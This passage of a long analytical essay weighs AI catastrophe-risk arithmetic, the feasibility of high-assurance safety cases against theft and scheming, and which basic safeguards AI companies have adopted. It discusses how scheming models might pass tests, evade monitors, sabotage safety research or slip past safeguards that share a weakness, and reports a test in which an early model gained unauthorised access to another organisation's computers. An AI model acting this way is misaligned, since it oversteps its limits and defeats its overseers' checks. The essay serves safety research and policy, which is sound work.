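Uncertainty about difficulty also makes it unlikely that any particular increase in effort will be decisive. If difficulty could vary by a factor of ten, 10 percent more effort raises the chance of success by about 4.1 percentage points. If it could vary by a factor of a thousand, the same increase adds only 1.4 points. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns people working on AI alignment against reasoning that the world is slightly off track, that one more big effort would fix this, and that nearly everything therefore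 depends on them. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that you probably won't make the difference but that the small chance you will can still justify the work.

People who work on a problem without solving it can normally rule out that it is very easy. Cotton-Barratt points out that this depends on being able to recognise success. Developers may not be able to do that with a scheming model. They could stop too early because they think they have passed the threshold, or keep working long after they have.

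### Several developers

This section has so far considered a single risk, but several companies are building advanced AI. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 26.6 percent.

| What changes | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.6% |
| One company goes from 6% to 0.25% | 22.1% |
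| All five go from 6% to 4% | 18.5% |
| All five go from 6% to 0.25% | 1.2% |

Total risk falls by 4.5 percentage points if one company with an excellent safety case cuts its own risk from 6 to 0.25 percent, and by about 8 points if all five companies cut theirs from 6 to 4 percent. Even if only three companies go to 4 percent and the other two do nothing, total risk falls to 21.8 percent, slightly lower than with one excellent safety case. If each unit of effort removes a third of a company's remaining risk, getting all five companies to 4 percent takes five units, while getting one company to 0.25 percent takes about eight.

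This is a strong argument against one company spending everything on its own high-assurance safety case while its rivals do nothing, but a much weaker one against a law, which would aim for the last row of the table.

The result also depends on the companies being equally dangerous. Suppose the leader has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other four have 2 percent each, for a total risk of 26.2 percent. If all five cut their risk by a third, the total falls to 17.9 percent. If only the leader changes, cutting its risk to 0.25 percent, the total falls to 8 percent. The strict standard reduces risk far more in this case, even though only one company meets it.

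The risks are also unlikely to be independent, since companies copy each other's methods and may all overlook the same problem. In the extreme case, the same hidden conditions determine whether everyone's safeguards fail, so any failure at a safer company also happens at a riskier one. The total risk is then the risk of the most dangerous company, which is 6 percent in the original example and lower than it would be if the risks were independent. Reducing one company's risk to 0.25 percent leaves the total at 6 percent, while reducing all five to 4 percent lowers it to 4 percent. But if four companies improve and one refuses, the total stays at 6 percent, so a single careless company matters much more than it would if the risks were independent.

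Real companies can affect each other's risk in other ways. One may publish a technique that makes its rivals safer, or build AI that catches a rival's dangerous system, as Karnofsky hopes. A careful company could then reduce total risk by much more than its own 6 percent.

When risks are independent and some are very high, the worst one deserves extra attention. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths give the example of two catastrophes that people have a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 percent, while raising the 40 percent to 80 percent makes it only 3.2 percent. In their experiment, participants who divided a fixed budget among several such risks spread it more evenly than they should have. The effect hardly matters for five companies that each pose a 6 percent risk, and Elga agrees that it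 is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90 percent.

### Risk that comes back every year

A company may also have to survive the same danger with every new model or every year of use. Suppose the world faces a constant yearly risk of catastrophe from AI.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 30 years | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 5% |
| 2% | 55% | 13% |
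| 0.1% | 97% | 90% |

Cutting the yearly risk of catastrophe from 3 to 2 percent makes survival for 30 years considerably more likely. But if the risk never falls further, catastrophe is still probable within a century, and the basic mitigation only delays it, on average from about 33 years away to about 50.

Time can be very valuable, though. Suppose the dangerous period lasts ten years, after which better methods bring the yearly risk down to 0.1 percent. If the yearly risk during those ten years is 3 percent, the chance of surviving all 30 years is 72 percent. If it is 2 percent, the chance is 80 percent. This gain lasts because the world is fairly safe after the first decade. Shortening the dangerous period from ten years to five, with the yearly risk still at 3 percent, would raise the chance even more, to 84 percent. A basic mitigation that slowed the search for better methods could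 therefore do more harm than good.

### What survival is worth

The value of reducing risk also depends on what happens to the survivors. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, presents a simple model in which reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value, and uses it to show which assumptions would make that value vast. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, develops the model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

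In the simplest form of the model, every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth 999 centuries.

Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, whatever the initial risk. Here *v* is the value of a century of human life, so cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. The first cut removes ten times as many percentage points, but in the more dangerous world, the future humanity can expect if it survives this century is worth a tenth as much. In this model, greater pessimism about risk doesn't make the same proportional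 cut more valuable, though pessimists usually think it does, and it makes each percentage point of reduction worth less.

If we hold later risks fixed, cutting this century's risk from 30 to 20 percent is worth about 13 times as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.25 percent, because it removes 10 percentage points of risk rather than 0.75. The second cut removes a larger fraction of the risk, three quarters rather than a third, but judging the cuts by those fractions compares people who expect different futures.

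A permanent reduction, which cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century, would instead produce a gain of *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the starting risk per century. With a starting risk of 20 percent, cutting every century's risk by 10 percent is worth just over half a century, and cutting it by 90 percent is worth 45 centuries.

If each unit of effort removes a third of the remaining risk, starting from 30 percent, and its effect lasts forever, the first unit adds about 1.7 centuries to the expected future and the twelfth adds about 144. The twelfth is worth 86 times as much as the first, the exact reverse of the result for a danger that strikes once. This is the best mathematical case for aiming at very low risk, but it assumes that a standard adopted today would still protect people thousands of years from now. Thorstad finds it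 hard to believe that effects would last that long.

The future could also be valuable if the danger passes. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for a while and then falls permanently to a low level. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
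|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Cutting risk by two percentage points can be worth 160 centuries if the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is close to zero. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth very little, because something else will probably kill everyone before the danger ends. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a related paper by Thorstad, the hypothesis requires less than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk below 1 percent per century. In the table, the value is enormous only when the danger is far shorter and the later risk far lower than that.

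Thorstad doubts this will happen. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but they might also invent more dangerous technology. Still, even a small chance that the danger is brief matters a lot. A 10 percent chance of the best case in the table would by itself make the two-point cut worth 16 centuries.

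Thorstad's paper deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period. Many people in the AI dispute expect this to happen within years or decades. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends Ord's model partly because a model with century-long steps can't represent AI timelines. If AI would either kill everyone soon or help make the world safe for good, cutting the risk by ten percentage points today is about as valuable as anything people could do, even if the reduction doesn't last.

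### Telling the curves apart

Advocates of basic mitigation assume that humanity is on a steep part of the curve and that the risk doesn't recur every year. The second assumption follows from Karnofsky's hope that early AI systems will help make later ones safe. Advocates of high assurance can accept that the first units of effort cut risk by the most percentage points. Their case is strongest if the risk recurs, if one leading company accounts for most of it, or if a law can raise every company's safety effort at once. Those who want a halt expect the risk to stay near 100 percent until people have done far more safety work than companies will allow time for, either because risk falls only past a distant threshold or because humanity is on the flat early part of the logistic curve.

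Experiments could test some of this. A company could stage 1,000 attacks against two monitoring systems, first separately and then together. Suppose 100 attacks get past the first system. If the second catches about a third of those, another layer may be worth adding, and the company can check whether a third system does equally well. If the second catches almost none of them, the systems share a weakness, and extra effort is reducing risk by less than before.

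Researchers could look for a threshold by training models with hidden aims and asking several teams to find them, giving each team better tools than the last. A success rate that climbs steadily would suggest that partial progress is useful. If every team failed until one had a tool that exposed all the aims, that would be evidence of a threshold. Researchers could also record how much work each new generation of models needs to reach the same level of safety. If the amount doubles every time, early successes are a poor guide to how hard the whole problem is.

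Accidents can show how closely the companies' risks are connected. If the same flaw causes near misses at three companies, a careful company can't assume that its own safeguards will hold when a rival's fail. If each near miss has a different cause, it is more reasonable to treat the risks as independent.

All of this evidence would come from AI that people can still study and switch off. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a separate problem with its own threshold could accept that risk falls smoothly with safety effort for present models and still expect that pattern to break down abruptly at superintelligence. That view could become less plausible if, in experiments on successive generations, methods developed for weaker models kept working on much stronger ones that researchers hadn't designed them for.

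## Whether very low risk can be shown in the time available

Experiments on successive generations of models take years, and AI companies may not have that long. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that a company in a hurry would probably fail to show that its AI is very safe. He was referring to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task a person could do remotely. If companies build and use such AI by the end of 2028, he puts their chance of producing a high-assurance safety case at under 20 percent.

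If this AI arrives in 2035 instead, his argument is much weaker, because most of it is about lack of time. His test for success is also demanding. The company has to keep the risk very low for every dangerous system it uses along the way, so it can't take big risks with earlier models to gather evidence about a later one. The safety case also has to cover theft, misalignment, and people inside the company using AI to seize power.

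### Where 0.25 percent comes from

The 0.25 percent limit is Greenblatt's guess at roughly how much risk would be acceptable under typical moral views if nobody were forcing the company to hurry. He thinks that below that level, the company could acceptably go ahead without waiting to make the AI even safer.

About 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year, and delaying AI means losing people it might have saved. Greenblatt guesses that an existential catastrophe caused by AI would kill a bit less than half of humanity on average, because people could lose control of the future but survive. If only deaths mattered and AI could prevent all of them, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than about 1.4 percentage points (0.7 divided by one half). Using the death rate for people under 50 in rich countries, about 0.2 percent, lowers that figure to 0.4 points.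 Anyone who also cares about humanity keeping control of its future should accept even less risk. Greenblatt is sympathetic to a limit of 1 percent, so the limit of 0.25 percent is not precise.

A limit for each company is also too loose if there are many companies. Greenblatt would prefer a budget of roughly 0.25 percent for the entire industry, forever. Five equally dangerous companies would then get about 0.05 percent each.

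### Security against the most capable states

Greenblatt thinks a high-assurance safety case would very likely need at least SL5 to deal with theft. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND (2024) defined after interviewing 32 experts.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | 2 |
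| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

At SL5, a company keeps its model weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. It supervises everyone who goes near the weights, and it makes its own hardware or gets it from an extremely reliable supplier. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers.

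Stopping "most" top-priority operations is far short of 99.75 percent reliability, but the company doesn't need to be that reliable, because theft is not in itself an existential catastrophe. Suppose a foreign state has a 20 percent chance of stealing the model, and a theft has a 5 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. The risk from theft is then 1 percent, four times the company's whole risk budget. To reduce it to 0.1 percent, the company would have to cut the chance of theft to 2 percent.

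Greenblatt mentions that less security could be enough if training a model were cheaper and faster for a rival than stealing one, because theft would then add little danger. But he thinks making theft that unattractive would very likely require SL5 anyway. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

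A nonprofit task force that includes security staff from AI companies is trying to make SL5 possible. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, years to work and up to $1 billion. One defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If a model takes up two terabytes and the connection carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who got past every other defence would still need more than seven months to send it out. The limit would also inconvenience the company, because staff training one model at several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives.

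The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Those dates are right at the end of Greenblatt's four years. The draft starts with buildings, hardware and staffing because companies can't add these at short notice, and chip makers need years to design new security features. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. They left defences specific to misaligned AI for a later version.

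A *Financial Times* report of December 2026 cited two unnamed people who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic itself had described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown techniques, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer did better.

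So with two years left, both companies are at least two levels short. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, says they would have to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that this could slow AI development. Greenblatt expects companies to refuse this kind of safety tax while their rivals avoid it. Governments could help, and in 2026 the American standards agency NIST published draft recommendations for securing AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

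On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems, as Faisal reports. The draft SL5 standard depends on encrypted connections and drives, so the task force may have to rethink parts of it.

### Ruling out scheming

Even perfect security would not show what goals the model has. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, estimates a chance of about 25 percent that the first AIs able to replace top human experts are scheming. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gave the same figure for goal-directed AI that is trained with standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme. A developer needs very strong evidence to lower that estimate from 25 percent to 0.25 percent.

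A *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a piece of evidence is. Here it is the chance of seeing the evidence if the model is harmless, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is scheming. The rule for updating is

odds of scheming afterwards = odds of scheming before ÷ likelihood ratio.

Suppose harmless models pass a test 98 percent of the time and schemers pass it 49 percent of the time. A pass is then twice as likely from a harmless model as from a schemer, so it halves the odds of scheming. If the chance of scheming was 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, a pass lowers the odds to 1 to 6, or about 14 percent. A second pass may lower them less. If a schemer passed the first test because it recognised that it was being tested, it will probably recognise the second test too, and the second pass will barely change the odds.

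Greenblatt imagines that nearly everything goes well. The AI's design makes hidden plotting difficult, experiments that try to produce schemers give reassuring results, and the AI itself behaves well. He thinks there is perhaps a 15 percent chance of this, and that it might lower his estimate to around 3 percent. That would already be a likelihood ratio of about 11. To reach 0.25 percent, the developer would need a further ratio of

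(3/97) ÷ (0.25/99.75), or about 12.3.

Greenblatt rounds this up to 13 to 1. A single new test could provide that ratio if it caught 92 percent of the schemers that had got past everything else and almost never failed a harmless model. The developer would also have to know that the test was this good without having real schemers to try it on.

The remaining reduction in risk could instead come from AI control, which Greenblatt considers promising. But for expert-beating AI, he thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that a company could not reduce risk tenfold and stay competitive, and about a 25 percent chance that it could not even manage a fourfold reduction. If the 15 percent chance of favourable evidence and the 60 percent chance of a tenfold reduction are independent, the chance of getting both is 9 percent, and a tenfold reduction would still be slightly too small.

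Researchers might also reach very low risk by working out in full detail how a model functions, which Greenblatt considers possible but very unlikely within four years. Simpler tools for reading a model's internals might be enough, but developers would struggle to confirm that the tools work on a model that is actually scheming.

A scheming model won't necessarily succeed. If only one in three would cause an existential catastrophe despite ordinary safeguards, a 3 percent chance of scheming means a 1 percent risk, and the developer would need to cut that by a factor of about four to reach 0.25 percent. The cut has to be larger, though, because the 0.25 percent must also cover theft, misuse and every later model.

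Greenblatt also points out that it may be much easier to have an 80 percent chance of being safe than an 80 percent chance of knowing that you are safe. Suppose 100 companies each build a model that outperforms experts. Eighty of the models are harmless, 20 are scheming, and all of them pass every test. Each company can honestly say that its model is 80 percent likely to be harmless, but none of the 80 with harmless models can prove that theirs is harmless.

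Outsiders also have to be able to check the proof. An expert might be convinced after months of studying the evidence, yet be unable to write an argument that an auditor could follow. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how a developer could argue from test results that a model isn't scheming, but notes that many of the assumptions this requires had not yet been confidently satisfied.

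The reasoning that models write out before they answer provides some evidence against scheming. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that these models know a lot about AI training, can reason at length about how to reach a goal, and sometimes cheat. Yet their written reasoning in ordinary training shows no trace of scheming, even in a model whose developers never pushed it to make its reasoning look harmless. If you expected a schemer to reveal itself there half the time, this absence gives another likelihood ratio of about 2 against scheming. Developers would need about seven independent pieces of evidence this strong to lower the probability of scheming from 25 to 0.25 percent.

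### Six extra years of research

Companies hope that AI will do much of this research. Greenblatt expects AI that speeds up research tenfold to arrive less than a year before AI that beats human experts. To be generous, he assumes a year with AI that triples the pace, then a full year with AI that multiplies it by ten. The first year adds two years' worth of work and the second adds nine. He halves the total, to about six extra years, because companies take time to adopt new systems, precautions slow them down, and safety work is hard to accelerate.

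About five of those six years come from the tenfold AI, which might be scheming too and could sabotage the research meant to show whether the next model is scheming. Greenblatt doubts that the tenfold AI would be even four times less likely to scheme than expert-beating AI, and a quarter of 25 percent is still about 6 percent. The company therefore first needs a high-assurance safety case for the tenfold AI, or at least a case that it won't sabotage important safety work. That case could be harder to make than the one for the next model, because the company would have had so little help from AI by then.

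Even an honest AI might speed up safety work less than other research. Checking whether a new chip runs faster is much easier than checking an argument that a model has no hidden aims. Some security work also involves buildings and people, so AI can't do it alone. Greenblatt is far more hopeful about what comes afterwards, because if a company could really trust AI that outperforms experts, it could hand over virtually all the remaining research.

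In 2026 the help was still well short of tenfold, at least at one leading company. Anthropic judged its model Claude Fable 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and found that it was speeding up research in line with existing trends. By then, Anthropic had become less sure of such judgements. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's models were scoring so highly on its best tests of AI research that the tests no longer revealed much.

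OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If expert-beating AI arrives at the end of that year, Greenblatt's generous schedule of one year at triple speed and one at ten times speed would have to begin almost immediately. More likely, either there will be fewer than six extra years, or expert-beating AI will come later than he assumed and leave people more time.

### What companies can show about present models

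Anthropic has already tried to make a careful argument about a real model in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The report relies on three main claims: experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous aims, tests of this model found none, and the model couldn't have undermined those tests. The third claim rests partly on Opus 4.6 being unreliable at complex tasks. This is the inability argument again, which gets weaker as models improve.

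METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026), which leaves open whether it was above or below 0.25 percent. METR also found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, but a company that has to make its safety case before release won't have that evidence.

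In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers during a cybersecurity test, but nobody knew about it until August. Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three similar incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. Anthropic found that case while gathering material for METR. The incident doesn't contradict METR's point, which was about public use, but it shows that knowing of no incidents is much weaker evidence of low risk than having had none.

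In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had taken place without those filters over eleven months. A safety case written during those months that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the document mildly reassuring overall, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them. That is a good reason to think better of Anthropic's honesty, but a company that keeps discovering such gaps months later can't rule out a risk of a quarter of a percent.

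### Settling for 1 or 5 percent

Showing that risk is below a looser limit is much easier. The table shows the likelihood ratio a developer needs if it counts every schemer as a catastrophe and ignores all other dangers.

| Acceptable risk | Starting from a 25% chance of scheming | Starting from a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 133 | 12 |
| 1% | 33 | 3 |
| 5% | 6 | Already met |

Greenblatt agrees that a case for 5 percent is more realistic, though he thinks it would still probably require SL5. He mainly doubts that it would change what companies do. A company that couldn't make the case might have to pause for years and lose its place at the frontier. He thinks companies probably wouldn't stop even if they believed they were imposing a 5 percent existential risk every year, though some might at more than 50 percent.

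He also thinks a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't stop, because it could use its powerful AI to reduce the danger from everyone else. When he wrote, few companies had officially said that slowing down for safety might ever be good. The chief executives' calls in September 2026 for a slowdown have weakened that part of his argument, but Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause.

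Tests that are useful only when the result is reassuring are hardly worth building if a bad result wouldn't stop anyone. Greenblatt prefers tests that could produce convincing evidence of danger or that show which safeguards work best.

In the 2024 discussion with Shlegeris, one participant thought a developer that tried could probably make a case for 1 to 5 percent risk even without understanding how its AI works inside, as long as the AI was very powerful but not arbitrarily powerful. The developer would combine several partial arguments. For example, experiments might show that serious misalignment is rare, while monitoring and readable reasoning made it hard for a scheming AI to act. Some of this could be fairly expensive. The participant still called 1 to 5 percent a horrifying level of risk, but one that might be worth taking if a war was about to start.

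### Bumpers and other middle courses

In a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and others, Google DeepMind set out a broad safety programme for AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental tasks. Developers would first train the model to have the right aims, using AI to help people judge its work. They would also monitor the model and restrict its access in case the training fails. Since nobody knows when such AI will arrive, DeepMind favours methods that developers can quickly add to their current way of building models. It presents these methods as components of safety cases but only briefly outlines how to combine them. DeepMind's separate safety policy from that year recommended security of about SL4 for AI that does AI research essentially without human involvement, one level below what Greenblatt thinks is necessary.

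Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, the 2025 essay that proposes about six separate safeguards, describes a process of trial and error. Developers train a model and audit it in several ways. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once a model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. The essay predicts, though not with certainty, that this will produce a well-aligned model after a fairly small number of attempts.

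Six mediocre safeguards could be very strong together. If each catches two thirds of schemers and their failures are independent, a schemer gets past all six about once in 730 tries, which would cut a 25 percent chance of scheming to about 0.05 percent. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the safeguards share a weakness that lets any schemer through, the remaining chance of scheming is about 1.7 percent. That would meet a limit of 5 percent but is almost seven times too high for a limit of 0.25 percent. To do better, the developer would have to show that a shared weakness is very unlikely, and better versions of the six safeguards wouldn't help with that.

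Repeating training until a model passes the audits creates a further problem. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a harmless model, and a misaligned one slips past the audits 2 percent of the time. The first model to pass has about a 2 percent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in 20 produces a harmless model, that chance rises to about 28 percent, because developers audit many more misaligned models for each harmless one. A model that passes on the first attempt is therefore more reassuring than one that passes on the fiftieth. The researcher thinks developers with excellent and varied safeguards might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three safeguards, even a few attempts could be too many.

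The essay recommends that a team look for weaknesses the safeguards share by deliberately building misaligned models designed to evade all of them at once. Developers learn what to fix if the team succeeds, but a failure gives them only indirect evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in many ways the team didn't try.

The essay covers AI around the level of human experts. It warns that the approach is likely to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning, because such an AI might get past the safeguards in ways no human tester would think of. Greenblatt's expert-beating AI would be close to that point or past it. The researcher hopes that by then, earlier AIs that passed the audits will be doing much of the safety research. If so, a schemer that went undetected at the first stage could help design the tests for the next.

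## Which basic measures are agreed on, and what they have achieved

The bumpers approach and the whole case for basic mitigation depend on ordinary safeguards working at least moderately well. Most experts believe they do. It is harder to measure how much good they have done, because a company can count the requests its filter blocked but can't tell how many catastrophes that prevented.

### What experts endorse

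In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked leaders from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 safety practices, with "I don't know" as an option. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reports that enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26 percent, and that Schuett's team concluded many respondents had no idea what it was. The respondents' knowledge of AI therefore didn't always extend to the measures they were rating.

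In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk if developers of large AI models adopted it. Eight measures stood out because they scored well on all four risks and many experts put them among their ten favourites.

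| Measure | Experts who agreed, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing a model's risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Having outsiders check how a company tests for dangerous abilities | 63–83% |
| Having outsiders audit a model before release | 62–87% |
| Giving boards, risk officers and internal auditors responsibility for risk | 59–79% |
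| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Red lines, set by outsiders, that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

This agreement is real, but it covers only four risks: disruption of critical sectors such as power and transport, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. None of them is an AI takeover, so a high score is little evidence of whether a measure would help against a scheming model.

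The survey also didn't measure how much each safeguard would help. Suppose one expert thinks a filter would prevent a tenth of biological attacks and another thinks it would prevent nine tenths. Both could agree that it effectively reduces the risk.

Uuk and colleagues chose measures that already looked promising, partly because other experts had recommended them, and shortened an earlier list of 37 after a workshop. The experts they surveyed were therefore likely to approve of most of the remaining measures. The results are also based on the assumption that the law requires each measure, that companies carry it out well and that competent regulators supervise them. Only six respondents (7.9 percent) worked in industry, where they might have seen what happens when none of these conditions is met.

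A technically feasible measure can still be a heavy burden on a company. At least 97 percent of the experts considered each of the eight measures feasible, including a halt whenever a model crosses a red line set by outsiders. Such a halt could make a company lose its place at the frontier. It is the kind of measure that people who want high assurance demand, yet at least slightly more than half of the experts endorsed it for every risk. The experts were not choosing between a less demanding programme and a strict one.

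Counting recommendations is another way to look for agreement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The most common were testing and auditing (127 entries) and risk management (125). Measures to give a model the right aims were rare, although the researchers consider them fundamentally important for preventing catastrophe. The count adds little independent support, since the 13 documents include both of the surveys above and later documents often borrow from earlier ones. Many entries also didn't specify which risk the measure was meant to reduce.

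*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger survey, asked 272 experts how severe different AI risks are, but not how well any measure would reduce them. It recommends studying measures separately, and notes that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix.

Six measures are both widely endorsed and fairly cheap:

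- testing a model for dangerous abilities before release
- letting outsiders test it too
- reporting incidents and near misses
- ordinary computer security
- filters against misuse
- logging what AI does inside the company and reviewing the logs.

The last of these wasn't among the eight favourites. It is on the list because people who disagree about much else, such as Shlegeris and Shah, think a small team could introduce it. Whether a measure is "fairly cheap" also depends on how thoroughly a company carries it out. Letting outsiders try a model for two weeks costs far less than giving auditors free access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices, which is closer to the second option.

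### Who has put them in place

The most detailed current comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and had seven experts grade them. No company got an overall grade above C+. The grades depend on how strict the experts are, so the facts behind them are more useful. The table shows what the institute found about four of the basic measures.

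| Company | Tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testing before release | Rewards for finding unsafe AI behaviour | Monitoring of AI used inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a private scheme | Promised |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, for biology, for two months | In use |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some kinds | If a risk assessment calls for it |
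| Meta | Yes | Yes | Mainly for privacy and security flaws | Promises reports based partly on monitoring |
| xAI | Some | None disclosed | No | None disclosed |
| Z.ai | No details | None | None found | In use, according to the company |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | None disclosed | None disclosed | None found | None disclosed |

The first four companies have adopted much of the list, and the last three have disclosed almost none of it. This supports one premise of the argument for basic mitigation, that companies have not yet adopted many measures that take little effort.

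The panel failed Z.ai, a Chinese company, on risk assessment. But Z.ai told the institute that it logs all inputs and outputs of its AI during internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity. If that is accurate, even a company that does little else for safety can take the measure that Shah considered most feasible.

The Future of Life Institute found that no company, even among the leaders, had commissioned independent experts to check its own tests of its flagship model. Nor had any company run a *human uplift trial* on that model. In such a trial, researchers give some volunteers access to the AI and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do at a task an attacker would need to master. Anthropic had run uplift trials on an earlier model, and an earlier Google model had been tested in a randomised trial with novices in a real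 laboratory. Without such a trial, a company may know that its model answers exam questions about viruses better than most virologists, but not whether those answers would help anyone make a virus.

Outside testing is often brief. The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave any outside tester before release lasted between two and three weeks. OpenAI's outside tests also finished after its staff had begun using the model widely. That order makes sense if the main worry is misuse by customers, but much less sense if it is misalignment, because a misaligned model could have sabotaged the company before the tests finished. Meta reported that its outside tests finished before broad internal use, so the better order is possible.

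A company may also do something it hasn't committed to. The panel praised OpenAI's outside testing as especially strong. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI's written policy only 10 percent for having outsiders vet its test methods, because the policy leaves this to the company's discretion. OpenAI could therefore stop without breaking its own rules.

The law may make one of these measures, outside audits, harder to drop. From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The auditor will check whether the company has met its obligations under the law, which centre on its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

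Tests reduce risk only if someone acts on the results, as some companies do. Anthropic kept strong protections on Claude Opus 4.7 after tests showed that it could provide information relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category, one step below the most dangerous. Meta concluded that Muse Spark would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and released it only with them. The panel found that xAI, by contrast, had no procedure connecting a worrying result to a decision about release.

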